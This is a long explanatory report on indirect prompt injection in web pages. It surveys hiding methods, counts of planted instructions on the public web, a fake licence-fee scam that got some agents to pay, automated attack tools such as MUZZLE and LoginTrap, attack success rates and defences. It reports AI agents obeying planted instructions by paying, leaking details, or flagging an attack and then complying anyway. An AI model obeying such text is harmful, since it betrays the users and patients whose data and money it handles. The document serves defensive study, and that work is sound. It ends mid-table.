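Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, shows the difference with a small test. In September 2026 Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections and planted six notes to AI assistants in it. The notes asked the assistant to do things such as run a command, email configuration files to an outside address and say that the £52 subscription was free. Four of the six reached the model:

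| Where Saxton put the note | Visible to a person? | Reached the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the code | No | No |
| Image description | Not normally | No |
| Block that the styling switches off | No | Yes |
| White text on a white background | No | Yes |
| Element one pixel in size | No | Yes |
| Ordinary note addressed to AI assistants | Yes | Yes |

Saxton then asked the model about the bins in three ways, once through an agent that could send email and run commands. Each time, the model gave the correct price, listed the four notes as untrusted text and followed none of their instructions. The test covered only one page and one person's home system, so it shows more about how conversion works than about how often models follow planted instructions.

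Whether hidden text reaches a model can depend on the tool that extracts it. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, HTML comments are invisible to human readers, but *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) explains that they still reach agents that read the raw text. In PDF files, according to *CrackedPDFs* (2026), an attacker can alter a font so that the letters on the screen differ from the characters that software extracts.

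One defence is to remove hidden text during conversion. The test system in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) can remove off-screen elements, invisible elements and zero-width characters. A filter like this has to recognise each hiding method, and there are many. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists several more, such as placing an image over the text, and argues that detection should not depend on the method. Software can instead compare what a person would see with what a model would receive. Khodayari and colleagues did something similar in their survey, loading each page in a real browser and checking whether the planted text was visible.

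### An advertisement with 24 injection attempts

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) gives the most detailed account of how attackers combine these methods. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection against such attacks and promotes its products in the report.

Unit 42's main example is a web page advertising "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Unit 42 found 24 separate injection attempts in the page's code, all apparently meant to get an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve the page's ad. The attackers had numbered and labelled their methods. They hid some of the text with styling and put some in parts of the code that a browser doesn't display. They also wrote a script that decoded an instruction and added it to the page after a delay, by which time a security scan might have finished.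 This last method works only if the visiting software runs scripts, and Chen and colleagues note that the major AI companies' crawlers do not.

The attackers may have used so many methods because they did not know how the reviewing system converted pages, and only one version had to get through. Unit 42 described the page as the first reported real-world attempt of its kind, but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad checker in use.

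Unit 42 classifies planted instructions in two ways. The first is by **intent**, which it grades by the harm that would follow if the attack worked:

- **Low:** making the AI system produce nonsense, or keeping it from copying the site
- **Medium:** influencing a hiring decision or a review
- **High:** getting a scam past a moderator, or triggering a payment
- **Critical:** deleting data, crashing a system or leaking sensitive information

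An instruction to email a patient's medication list would be graded critical. The grade does not reflect how likely an attack is to work, because Unit 42 could rarely determine that. One "critical" example is a line on a website instructing AI systems to delete their database, which would have no effect on an assistant without database access.

The second classification is by **construction**, meaning how the attacker places the text on the page and how they word or disguise it to get past the model's safeguards. Unit 42 counted 22 techniques in all. It gives these shares for the planted instructions in its data, but not the number of pages behind them:

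| What Unit 42 classified | Most common types |
|---|---|
| Intent | Irrelevant output 28.6%, data destruction 14.2%, getting past content moderation 9.5% |
| Placement | Visible plain text 37.8%, hidden in code attributes 19.8%, switched off by styling 16.9% |
| Wording or disguise | Social engineering 85.2%, imitation of code or data formats 7.0%, several languages 2.1% |

The advertisement was unusual, since 75.8% of the pages had only one planted instruction. More than a third of the instructions were in visible text, sometimes in a footer where few people would look, and another 32% used some kind of styling trick. About 70% of the instructions therefore used the kinds of methods that survived conversion in Saxton's test. The 19.8% in code attributes, where image descriptions are stored, would often have been lost.

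### Being obeyed

"Social engineering" here means wording that makes an instruction seem legitimate or urgent, for instance by presenting it as a security update or a compliance test. It was far more common than technical disguises such as encoded text or look-alike letters. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds.

A model may still ignore an instruction that has passed every earlier step. Zhou and colleagues put 104 planted instructions in front of two small models without using their filter, and could not confirm that either model obeyed any of them. The type of text clearly affects whether a model obeys, and a later section covers how often current models do.

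Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They put fabricated material directly into the search results, so it did not have to rank in a search, and tried to make the model recommend a particular product or service. Hidden instructions succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on average. Several fake sources that appeared to agree independently succeeded in 24.8%, and a fake authority cited by other fake pages succeeded in 37.2%. The pages in these last two attacks stated their false claims openly and gave the model no instructions.

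## What has been found on the public web

Chen, Ren and colleagues wrote the fake sources in their experiment themselves. Researchers search archives of real web pages to learn what instructions other people plant. These archives show how common planted instructions are and often what they were meant to do. They don't record the AI systems that later read a page, so they can't show how often an attack succeeded.

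### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari and colleagues made one of the first large counts of prompt injections on the public web. They processed about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

The search used 3,963 phrases, made by swapping synonyms into the wording of known attacks, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. A program found 27,860 matches in the archive. Two reviewers checked the matches, labelling near-identical cases as a group, and removed text that only discussed the attack. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in a million and one host in 87,000.

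The true number is certainly higher, because a search for stock English phrases misses other languages, text inside images and instructions with unusual wording. The planted commands that worked best in Ye and colleagues' experiments sounded like the user, and such commands might contain none of the phrases. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, including most social media, and a site that cloaks its content could give the archive a clean copy.

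The rate per archived page also differs from the rate per page an assistant reads. Planted instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. A search about warfarin will mostly return well-known sites, so the pharmacist's assistant probably reads fewer planted instructions than the average rate suggests.

The researchers also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The added examples help describe what instructions people plant, but not how common they are, because the researchers searched these services only for pages that matched their phrases.

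Just 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions, with only small differences in wording between copies of the same template. The most common, which tells the model to return random numbers, occurs 3,504 times. Another, which tells it to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the data, and almost always on only one page per host. There are therefore probably far fewer people planting instructions than hosts containing them. A filter that recognised the 54 templates would catch nearly all the instructions in this collection, but an attacker could get past it by writing a new one.

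Many of the instructions were also old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained a planted instruction. This figure does not measure growth, because the sample left out any page whose owner had removed an instruction before October 2025.

### Who plants instructions, and why

In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 81% of the instructions on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and only 2% were in comments and similar contributions from users. The 81% includes fraudsters who set up their own websites as well as harmless site owners.

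Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 instructions by aim. One instruction can have several aims, so the counts below add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers, or repeat a word millions of times |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
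| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a set phrase in a form or job application |
| Replace the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promote a page, product or person | 1,521 | 139 | Treat this page as the authoritative source |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or login keys |

The researchers class disruption as offensive and protection as defensive, but the two overlap heavily. In one example, a site's author tells the model to return random numbers and then declares that any company training AI on the site gives up its intellectual property, evidently to punish companies for copying the site. Programs that collect web pages for AI developers are the most common target overall.

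Prompt injection used for promotion is closer to fraud. For example, one job candidate's page contained instructions for AI screening systems to give the candidate a perfect score in every category and take five points off every other candidate.

Attempts to obtain secrets make up less than 0.1% of the total, and at least one looks like a joke. It instructs any language model reading the page to email a complete copy of its prompt to a given address, along with a limerick about cheese. Even if the instruction was written as a joke, the pharmacist's AI assistant could disclose the patient's medication list by obeying it, since the list would be in the same context window.

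Some of the instructions that expose bots also depend on an agent contacting an outside server. In one example, the agent must request a certain page and supply its model name and the answer to a sum. The site's owner learns only that an AI system visited, but an attacker could use the same step to collect data.

About 87% of the instructions were invisible to human visitors. Most of these were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code. Unit 42 reported a much larger share in visible text, probably in part because its data did not include technical headers (discussed below), where Khodayari and colleagues found hidden instructions most often. Many of the hidden instructions would never reach an assistant like the pharmacist's, because converting a page to plain text usually removes headers and comments.

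### Testing the instructions on 13 models

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models obey the instructions people have planted in web pages. They randomly selected 100 different instructions, each with a page that contained it, and had 13 models summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked each answer by hand.

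| Format of the page | What the model received | Obeyed | Ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The text without any code | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | A structured description of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's full code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The full code plus the technical headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The errors make HTML and raw responses look safer than they are. A page's code is much longer than its text, and some pages did not fit into a model's context window. In those runs the model produced no usable summary, so it had no real opportunity to follow the injected instruction. Excluding the errors raises the rate from 1.1% to about 1.4% for HTML and from 0.2% to about 0.3% for raw responses. The rate for plain text is still clearly higher. The researchers' explanation is that code shows a model where a sentence was, such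 as in a comment or a hidden block, whereas in plain text the sentence looks like part of the article.

This matters for the pharmacist because Anthropic's web fetch tool returns pages as plain text. The 3.9% may be too low for that format. If the researchers' conversion also discarded headers and comments, some of the 100 instructions never reached the models as plain text, and the models obeyed more than 3.9% of those that did.

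Small models followed the injected instructions most often, in 4.2% of all runs and 8.0% of those with plain text. Closed models, which cannot be downloaded, followed them in 0.6% of runs (5 of 800). This figure is weak evidence about other commercial models because only two closed models were tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini. It also averages over all four formats. On plain text alone, every group except the small models followed the instructions in 2.4% to 3.4% of runs, which is the better guide for a hospital whose assistant reads plain text.

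The closed models also flagged attacks most often, in 25% of their runs. In six runs across the whole experiment, a model flagged the planted instruction but still followed it, in one case by switching to German.

The models only summarised pages and had no tools for sending messages or opening records, so the experiment cannot show whether a model that returned random numbers would also have emailed a file. Khodayari and colleagues warn that an agent could be more or less vulnerable than these figures suggest, depending on its task and safeguards. Most of the 100 instructions were also crude, and nobody had adapted them to a particular model.

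### A 32% rise from an unknown base

Google published its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its analysts first looked for well-known phrases, as Khodayari and colleagues had. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess each passage's purpose and whether it seemed out of place in the document, before reviewing the results by hand.

Most of the prompt injections found were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion in search results, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One prank was an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for AI assistants to change their tone.

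A small category of malicious injections contained attempts to steal data and commands to delete all the files on a user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and found little sophistication anywhere. Security researchers had published effective data-theft methods in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them. Many of the malicious injections seemed to come from individual site owners who were experimenting.

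Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. This is poor evidence of a trend because Google did not publish the number of cases. A rise from 50 to 66 would also be 32%, and could easily reflect a few new websites. Google's forecast that attacks will become more common and more sophisticated rests at least as much on its reasoning that AI systems are more valuable targets now that they can do more, and that attackers can use AI agents to automate their own work.

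### Instructions in HTTP headers

About half of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected were in HTTP headers, short lines of technical information, such as the file type, that a server sends before a web page. Browsers use the headers but do not display them to visitors. The instructions in headers were mostly under invented names such as "X-AI".

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) describes a more detailed search by Signals Corps, a company that sells security for AI agents. The search covered 217 million web server responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 collection, and found 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI systems. Of these sites, 7,271 only pointed the AI system to another resource, such as a file of notes for AI readers called llms.txt. Only 30 sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks. The few injections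 that requested a real action could succeed only if the agent was able to carry it out, for example by having access to a database.

Signals Corps would benefit from a frightening result, so its low count is fairly credible. It is also compatible with the much larger count from Khodayari and colleagues, who counted every instruction separately. A few sites that send the same header with every page can produce thousands of instructions.

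A header can affect a model only if the software that fetches the page passes it on. Andrews tested this with three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Everyday tasks, such as checking whether a site was online, exposed the models to the test headers, but the models did not act on them by default. When the user's prompt told the models to follow the site's directions, they followed those in the headers in 7 of 9 runs.

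Nine runs are very few, but the result suggests a practical risk. A pharmacist might reasonably ask an assistant to follow the dosing guidance on a manufacturer's page. If the assistant took this as permission to follow everything the manufacturer's server sent, it would treat an instruction in a header as if the pharmacist had given it.

The search also found 139 sites with a header recording whether the server had identified its visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had. Identifying bots is the first step in cloaking, but nothing indicates that these sites sent bots different pages. A week later, Signals Corps published a similar search of llms.txt files from 113,457 sites and reported injection attempts in two.

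### A fake licence fee and a fake finance site

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two cases that look much more like crime. Only the first of the two websites contained a request for money, although the report is sometimes cited as evidence of two payment scams.

That website posed as the documentation for software that programmers might want to install. Its creators had filled the page with search terms so that an AI agent looking for the software would find it. In hidden text, they told the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence. They repeated the offer in the page's structured data, which is code that describes a page to search engines and that some agents may trust more than ordinary text. An agent could pay by card or in cryptocurrency, and a cryptocurrency payment produced a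 fake licence key.

People who opened the page saw the same payment options, so the scam could also deceive human programmers. Zscaler traced the scam to a GitHub account with ten code repositories, each linked to a similar website.

The second website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments, at an address that differed from the real one only in its ending. It contained hidden instructions for AI systems to rank the site first in answers to questions about DeBank, including whether DeBank was safe. An AI search assistant that followed them could send people looking for DeBank to the imitation.

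Zscaler tested both websites on 26 models. For the first, it built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, with no spending limit and no real money. The agent paid the fee when it ran on four of the models: two older Llama models from Meta, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. For the second, Zscaler asked each model which addresses it could trust for DeBank. No model accepted the imitation when it could also see the official site. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the imitation when it could see other web sources too, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had no other information.

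These results come from Zscaler's own sandbox, a closed test environment, although Zscaler calls them "measurable real-world impact". The websites and the attempt to take money from AI agents were real, but Zscaler does not report a victim whose agent paid. The cryptocurrency account had received payments, but these were larger than the fee, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks.

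The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, attributes financial losses to the two campaigns, though Zscaler documented none. An AI system generated that summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the database as its official view. Anyone using such a database to count real attacks would count the reported losses as a real theft.

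### Tools for sale on criminal forums

Websites show only attacks that people have already published. To learn what criminals are preparing, the security company Proofpoint monitors closed forums where they trade. According to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, members increasingly discuss indirect prompt injection, and some are developing and advertising tools for it. Their ideas include hiding instructions in calendar invitations and combining them with malicious advertising.

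Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, adds that some of these services start at about $150 a month and help customers make malicious emails and PDF files. Other tools were designed for web pages. Proofpoint also documented tests of a PDF containing instructions for an AI agent to find spreadsheets and send them out. Hospitals keep a lot of patient data in spreadsheets, so this comes closer to threatening patients than almost anything found in the web searches, although the instructions would arrive in a document rather than a web page.

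When Proofpoint made these observations in July 2026, several of the techniques were still experimental, and the company had not established that criminals were using them widely. Criminals who advertise a product expect customers, but they have as much reason as any other seller to exaggerate, so an advertisement does not show that the product works. Proofpoint also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells email protection.

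### Pranks or a working criminal method?

People draw very different conclusions from this evidence. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents, citing searches by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google describes its own results in much less alarming terms. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that prompt injection in web pages "is not yet a dominant threat" and regard most of what they found as a way for site owners to obstruct AI systems that use their content.

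The counts support the calmer view of prompt injection on the public web. Pranks made up 22 of the 30 injection attempts in the Signals Corps search, and only 13 of the 15,387 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected were meant to extract secrets. Calling the method "operational" would also imply that criminals regularly profit from it, but neither Google nor Zscaler documents anyone who did.

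But counting pages is a poor way to measure crime. A thief needs only one page that the right agent opens, and has good reason to keep that page out of public archives. Zscaler's first campaign involved about ten websites, which would hardly register among 24.8 million hosts. Yet it combined search manipulation, hidden text, structured data and a believable excuse for a small payment, which made it much more organised than the experiments and pranks found in Google's search a few months earlier. Criminals have evidently begun trying to make money this way, and the large number of pranks is no reason to expect the criminals to fail.

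### Any sign of attacks on health care

None of the examples that Khodayari and colleagues, Google or Zscaler describe mentions a hospital, a patient record or a health insurer. Khodayari and colleagues found raised rates on sites for job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services, among others. The other websites in the payment campaign that Zscaler describes appear from their names to be about restaurant bookings, running shoes and visa applications. Zhang and colleagues mention the closest health-related case, an online supplements community whose moderators were already dealing with planted recommendations.

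These searches were not designed to find medical targets, so they could have missed an attack on a hospital. An attacker interested in one hospital might prefer an email or a referral letter, which no web archive contains. A general instruction, such as the request for a copy of the prompt and a limerick, could also affect a hospital without mentioning one.

Khodayari and colleagues found that instructions meant to extract secrets or run commands were aimed mainly at customer-support agents. They point out that these agents often have access to users' data and internal systems, so even a rare attack could have serious consequences. Some hospital chatbots for patients do much the same work as customer-support agents.

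## How often models obey planted instructions

The two closed models that Khodayari and colleagues tested obeyed planted instructions in 0.6% of runs. In another 2026 experiment, described below, web agents gave away private information in 86% of attacks. Both figures are attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the model follows the planted instruction. They differ mainly because the researchers set up their tests differently. To interpret a rate, a hospital needs to know how many tries the attacker had, what task the model was doing and whether the attacker could revise the attack.

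### What changes an attack success rate

VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported unusually detailed figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. In one test, the model operated a computer through its screen, as a person would. A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. When the attacker had 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

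These figures also show that some situations are much easier to exploit than others, and that repeating an attack in a difficult one gains the attacker little. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would give the attacker an 86% chance of succeeding at least once, and 200 would make success nearly certain. But about a fifth of the time, all 200 attempts failed.

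The task matters at least as much. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, even without the extra safeguards. A hospital that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model operate a browser.

The third factor is whether the attacker can adapt. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, and developers can train a model to resist nearly all of them. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text in response to the defence and tries again. An outsider would get little feedback from a hospital's assistant, but could subscribe to the same commercial model, test attacks on it and publish only the version that worked. The hospital's assistant might then open the page only once, but the attacker would already have refined the text over many attempts.

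### The developers' own figures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI averaged these rates over individual queries, so they don't show how often an attacker with 200 tries would succeed at least once. OpenAI also trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker it used in the test, and a different kind might succeed more often.

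TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives more detail on the earlier results, reporting that indirect attacks succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time across the three GPT-5.6 models. Direct attacks on the largest model, Sol, succeeded only about 0.05% of the time. A hospital should therefore be wary of a supplier that quotes a single rate for "prompt injection", because the rate for text typed by users is a poor predictor of the rate for text on web pages.

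Attack success rates in Anthropic's more recent coding results are also low. According to the digital agency Digital Applied (2026), the June system card for Claude Fable 5 gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
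| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, at least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks, average per query | 3.77% |
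| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect attacks, average per query | 0.21% |

The figures in the table come from different tests, so they don't rank the models. Opus 4.8 appears to do worse at coding than the older Opus 4.6, probably because it faced a harder test. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, since each chose its own attacks, tasks and way of counting. The best evidence of progress comes from comparing two models in the same test, as with Sol and Astra or Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The figures are a few months old, and both companies have released newer models since.

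### Public competitions

In public red-teaming competitions, outsiders try to break AI systems for prizes. These competitions avoid one weakness of the system cards, because the developer does not choose the attacks. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, runs the best-known ones.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 tries. These results include direct attacks as well as indirect ones.

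*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition focused on indirect attacks, in which participants had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of its final answer. In the pharmacist's case, the assistant would answer the question about warfarin normally and not mention the email it had just sent. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attacks worked on several companies' models, so a hospital can't assume that an attacker would need a new one for each product.

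Newer models seem to do better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with different safeguards, had the lowest attack success rate so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. However, a benchmark reuses existing attacks, whereas contestants can write new ones for the model they are attacking.

### MUZZLE: automating the search for attacks

The competitions depended on hundreds of people. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, automated much of the same work for agents that operate a web browser. Their system, released in February, uses several language models to attack another one in three phases:

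1. **Reconnaissance.** The system gives the agent an ordinary task and records what it reads and does. It then ranks the parts of each page by how much attention the agent pays to them and how easily an attacker could exploit them.
2. **Attack synthesis.** It puts a placeholder in the highest-ranked spot and runs the agent again to see how it reasons about that text. It uses this reasoning to write an instruction that fits the situation.
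3. **Reflection.** It runs the whole task with the instruction in place, and another model judges whether the attack worked. If not, the system changes the wording or tries another spot.

The researchers ran these tests in a closed environment with working copies of connected web applications. They used three language models and two agent designs, and gave the attacking system ten aims, including leaking information and preventing the agent from finishing its task. The system found 44 different attacks on four applications. Three of the attacks crossed from one application to another. A stranger would need this kind of attack to make text on a drug information page cause the pharmacist's assistant to send an email.

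The figure of 44 is a count of attacks discovered, so it can't be compared with the percentages above. But it shows that finding attacks no longer requires a skilled person to choose each page and write each instruction. During the search, the attacker must read the traffic between a copy of the agent and its language model, which anyone who runs the agent on their own computer can do. To use the attack, they need only an ordinary account that can post a comment, fill in a profile or send a message.

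### LoginTrap: a request that looks routine

The 86% figure comes from *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a web page could trick an agent into signing in when its task didn't require it. In the experiment, the attacker controlled a copy of a genuine web page but did not know the user's task, the agent's design or the language model it used.

The researchers added a pop-up window to each copied page. It contained a statement that the visitor needed to log in to continue, a link to a login page and a button to close the window. They produced the statements with a method inspired by fuzzing, a software testing technique that generates many variations of an input to find one that causes a failure. The link led to a fake login page with a description that a language model had written to match the original site. The page had a form for sensitive details, and the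 attack succeeded if the agent entered details from the background information the user had given it.

On average, the attack succeeded 86% of the time across the language models tested and 79% across different agent designs. The agents could have closed the pop-up and continued with the task. Guo and colleagues attribute the attack's success partly to its indirectness. The pop-up presents logging in as a step towards what the user wants, rather than asking for private data, which might have given the attack away.

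This makes it hard to dismiss the result by citing the low rates in the system cards. A model trained to reject suspicious commands still has to follow ordinary directions on websites, such as "choose a date" or "sign in to see your results". Many professional drug references require a login, so the pharmacist would not want an assistant that refused every login request. The agent has to judge whether this login is necessary and whether the site is genuine, and people often get that wrong too.

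The 86% rate applies to agents that were already on the copied page and had the sensitive details from the start. It leaves out the difficulty of getting an agent to that page, so it doesn't measure how likely an agent browsing the web is to reveal a password. A hospital assistant with no passwords in its context window could not have typed them into the form.

### Four kinds of defence

Developers can reduce these rates in four main ways: training the model to rank instructions, marking untrusted text, training the model against attacks, and using separate software to detect attacks.

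Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe the first method, which OpenAI developed, in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They generated training examples in which instructions came from sources with different levels of authority. They trained the model to follow a lower-ranking instruction when it fitted the higher-ranking ones, and to answer as if it were not there when it conflicted with them. For a planted command in a search result, the correct answer was therefore the one the model would have given without the command. This teaches the model the ranking described earlier, but it may still misjudge which source an instruction came from.

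Marking untrusted text makes that judgement easier. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Microsoft researchers marked it in three ways. They put special symbols around the text, inserted a symbol between all its words, or encoded the whole text in a form the model can read. In each case, the system prompt explained the marking and told the model not to obey marked text. In their experiments, marking reduced attack success from over 50% to below 2% against attacks that were not designed to get around it. Encoding gave the strongest protection, but only capable models can read encoded text reliably.

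In adversarial training, developers attack the model during training and reward it for resisting. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which sends a prompt to the target model and revises it based on the response. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs, which shape a model's behaviour after its initial training. It then used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed one-sixth as often on the company's hardest test of direct injection. Astra continued this approach. A model could resist every attack by ignoring everything it reads, so the training also has to preserve its ability to complete legitimate tasks.

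A detector is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that examines text before the main model reads it or an action before the agent carries it out. Developers can update a detector without retraining the main model. The main difficulty is that planted instructions are rare, so most alarms would be false. The filter that Zhou and colleagues tested wrongly withheld about 0.6% of clean results. At that error rate, a million random web pages would produce about 6,000 false alarms and, at eight planted pages in a million, at most eight real ones. Hospital staff would not review 6,000 warnings to find eight attacks, so the software would have to discard flagged pages automatically. That is acceptable for a drug question with many good sources, but less so when the flagged document is a patient's only referral letter.

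### Testing defences against an attacker who adapts

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it on existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that this gets the order wrong, because a real attacker can study a defence before choosing an attack. Their team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences included marking, special training and detectors.

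Their automated attacks all repeated a cycle of proposing text, scoring how close it came to working, and using the best attempts to write new ones. One version used the model's internal calculations to choose changes. Another trained an attacking model by trial and error, and a third had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences for a share of $20,000.

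The originally reported attack success rates were close to zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them, including spotlighting. Three of the four detectors also failed more than 90% of the time, and the best one failed 71% of the time. Together, the human participants defeated every defence they faced.

These results are strong evidence against trusting a defence that has passed only a static test, but weaker evidence about how vulnerable a hospital's assistant is. The attackers could make many attempts and see the result of each, and some of their methods needed access to a model's internals, which commercial customers do not have. The researchers also tested each defence separately. A commercial product may combine several, and an attack that gets past a detector may still fail to make the model follow the planted instructions.

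OpenAI's work with GPT-Red addresses part of the criticism by using an adaptive attacker in both training and testing. The most relevant evidence that the resistance carries over to new attackers comes from jailbreaks. OpenAI tested Astra against attackers it had kept out of training, which could adjust their strategy during a conversation. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, which counted a model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. A similar worst-case figure for indirect injection, from attackers outside the company, would be more informative than the average of 99.79%.

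### The argument that no complete cure exists

Many specialists expect that these methods will reduce prompt injection but never eliminate it. Their argument has four premises:

1. A useful assistant must read text that strangers have written.
2. That text enters the context window alongside the legitimate instructions, and nothing in the model makes it impossible to obey.
3. Whether the model obeys therefore depends on learned behaviour, which can fail on unfamiliar text.
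4. Attackers can write whatever they like and keep trying until they find such text.

If all four are true, some text that the model will wrongly obey probably always exists, and a determined attacker may find it.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains the second premise by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written website inserts whatever a visitor types in a form directly into a command, so a visitor can change the command by typing SQL. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the command with gaps in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text only as a value to store or look up. Language models have no equivalent, and David C worries that developers will assume prompt injection has a similar fix and build systems that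 depend on one.

Researchers are trying to change this with methods such as ASIDE, described earlier, which marks data inside the model in a way an outsider can't imitate. If such methods worked perfectly, the model could always identify which text came from a web page, and the second premise would be much weaker. The model would still have to determine how that text should affect its actions. For example, if a page correctly states that a guideline has moved to a new address, a good assistant should go there. LoginTrap exploits such decisions, so perfect labels alone would not stop it.

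The third premise is the most uncertain. Failures have become rarer with each round of training, and nobody has proved that they can't become too rare for an attacker to find. The argument therefore gives reason to expect that prompt injection will remain possible, but doesn't prove it. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, about its browser with a built-in agent, compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI sells the browser, so it had an incentive to sound more confident about a solution.

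### Can a low rate be good enough?

The usual reply is that a hospital doesn't need to prevent every attack. Staff sometimes fall for fraudulent emails, but hospitals still use email because the benefits are large and they can limit the damage. The remaining risk from an assistant may also be tolerable if it obeys few enough planted instructions and limits on its access keep each mistake small.

Whether a rate is low enough depends on how often the assistant encounters planted instructions. An assistant that obeys 0.6% of the time, the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found for closed models, has about a 45% chance of obeying at least once in 100 independent exposures (1 − 0.994^100).

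An assistant that opens pages at random would rarely encounter planted instructions. At eight planted pages per million, it would encounter about eight in a million page reads. If it obeyed 0.6% of the instructions it encountered, that would lead to about 0.05 obeyed instructions (8 × 0.006). It would have to read around 20 million pages, on average, to obey one. The table repeats both calculations with two other rates.

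| Chance of obeying per exposure | At least one obeyed in 100 exposures | Obeyed instructions expected in a million random page reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21%, GPT-6 Astra's rate in OpenAI's test | 19% | 0.02 |
| 0.6%, closed models in all page formats | 45% | 0.05 |
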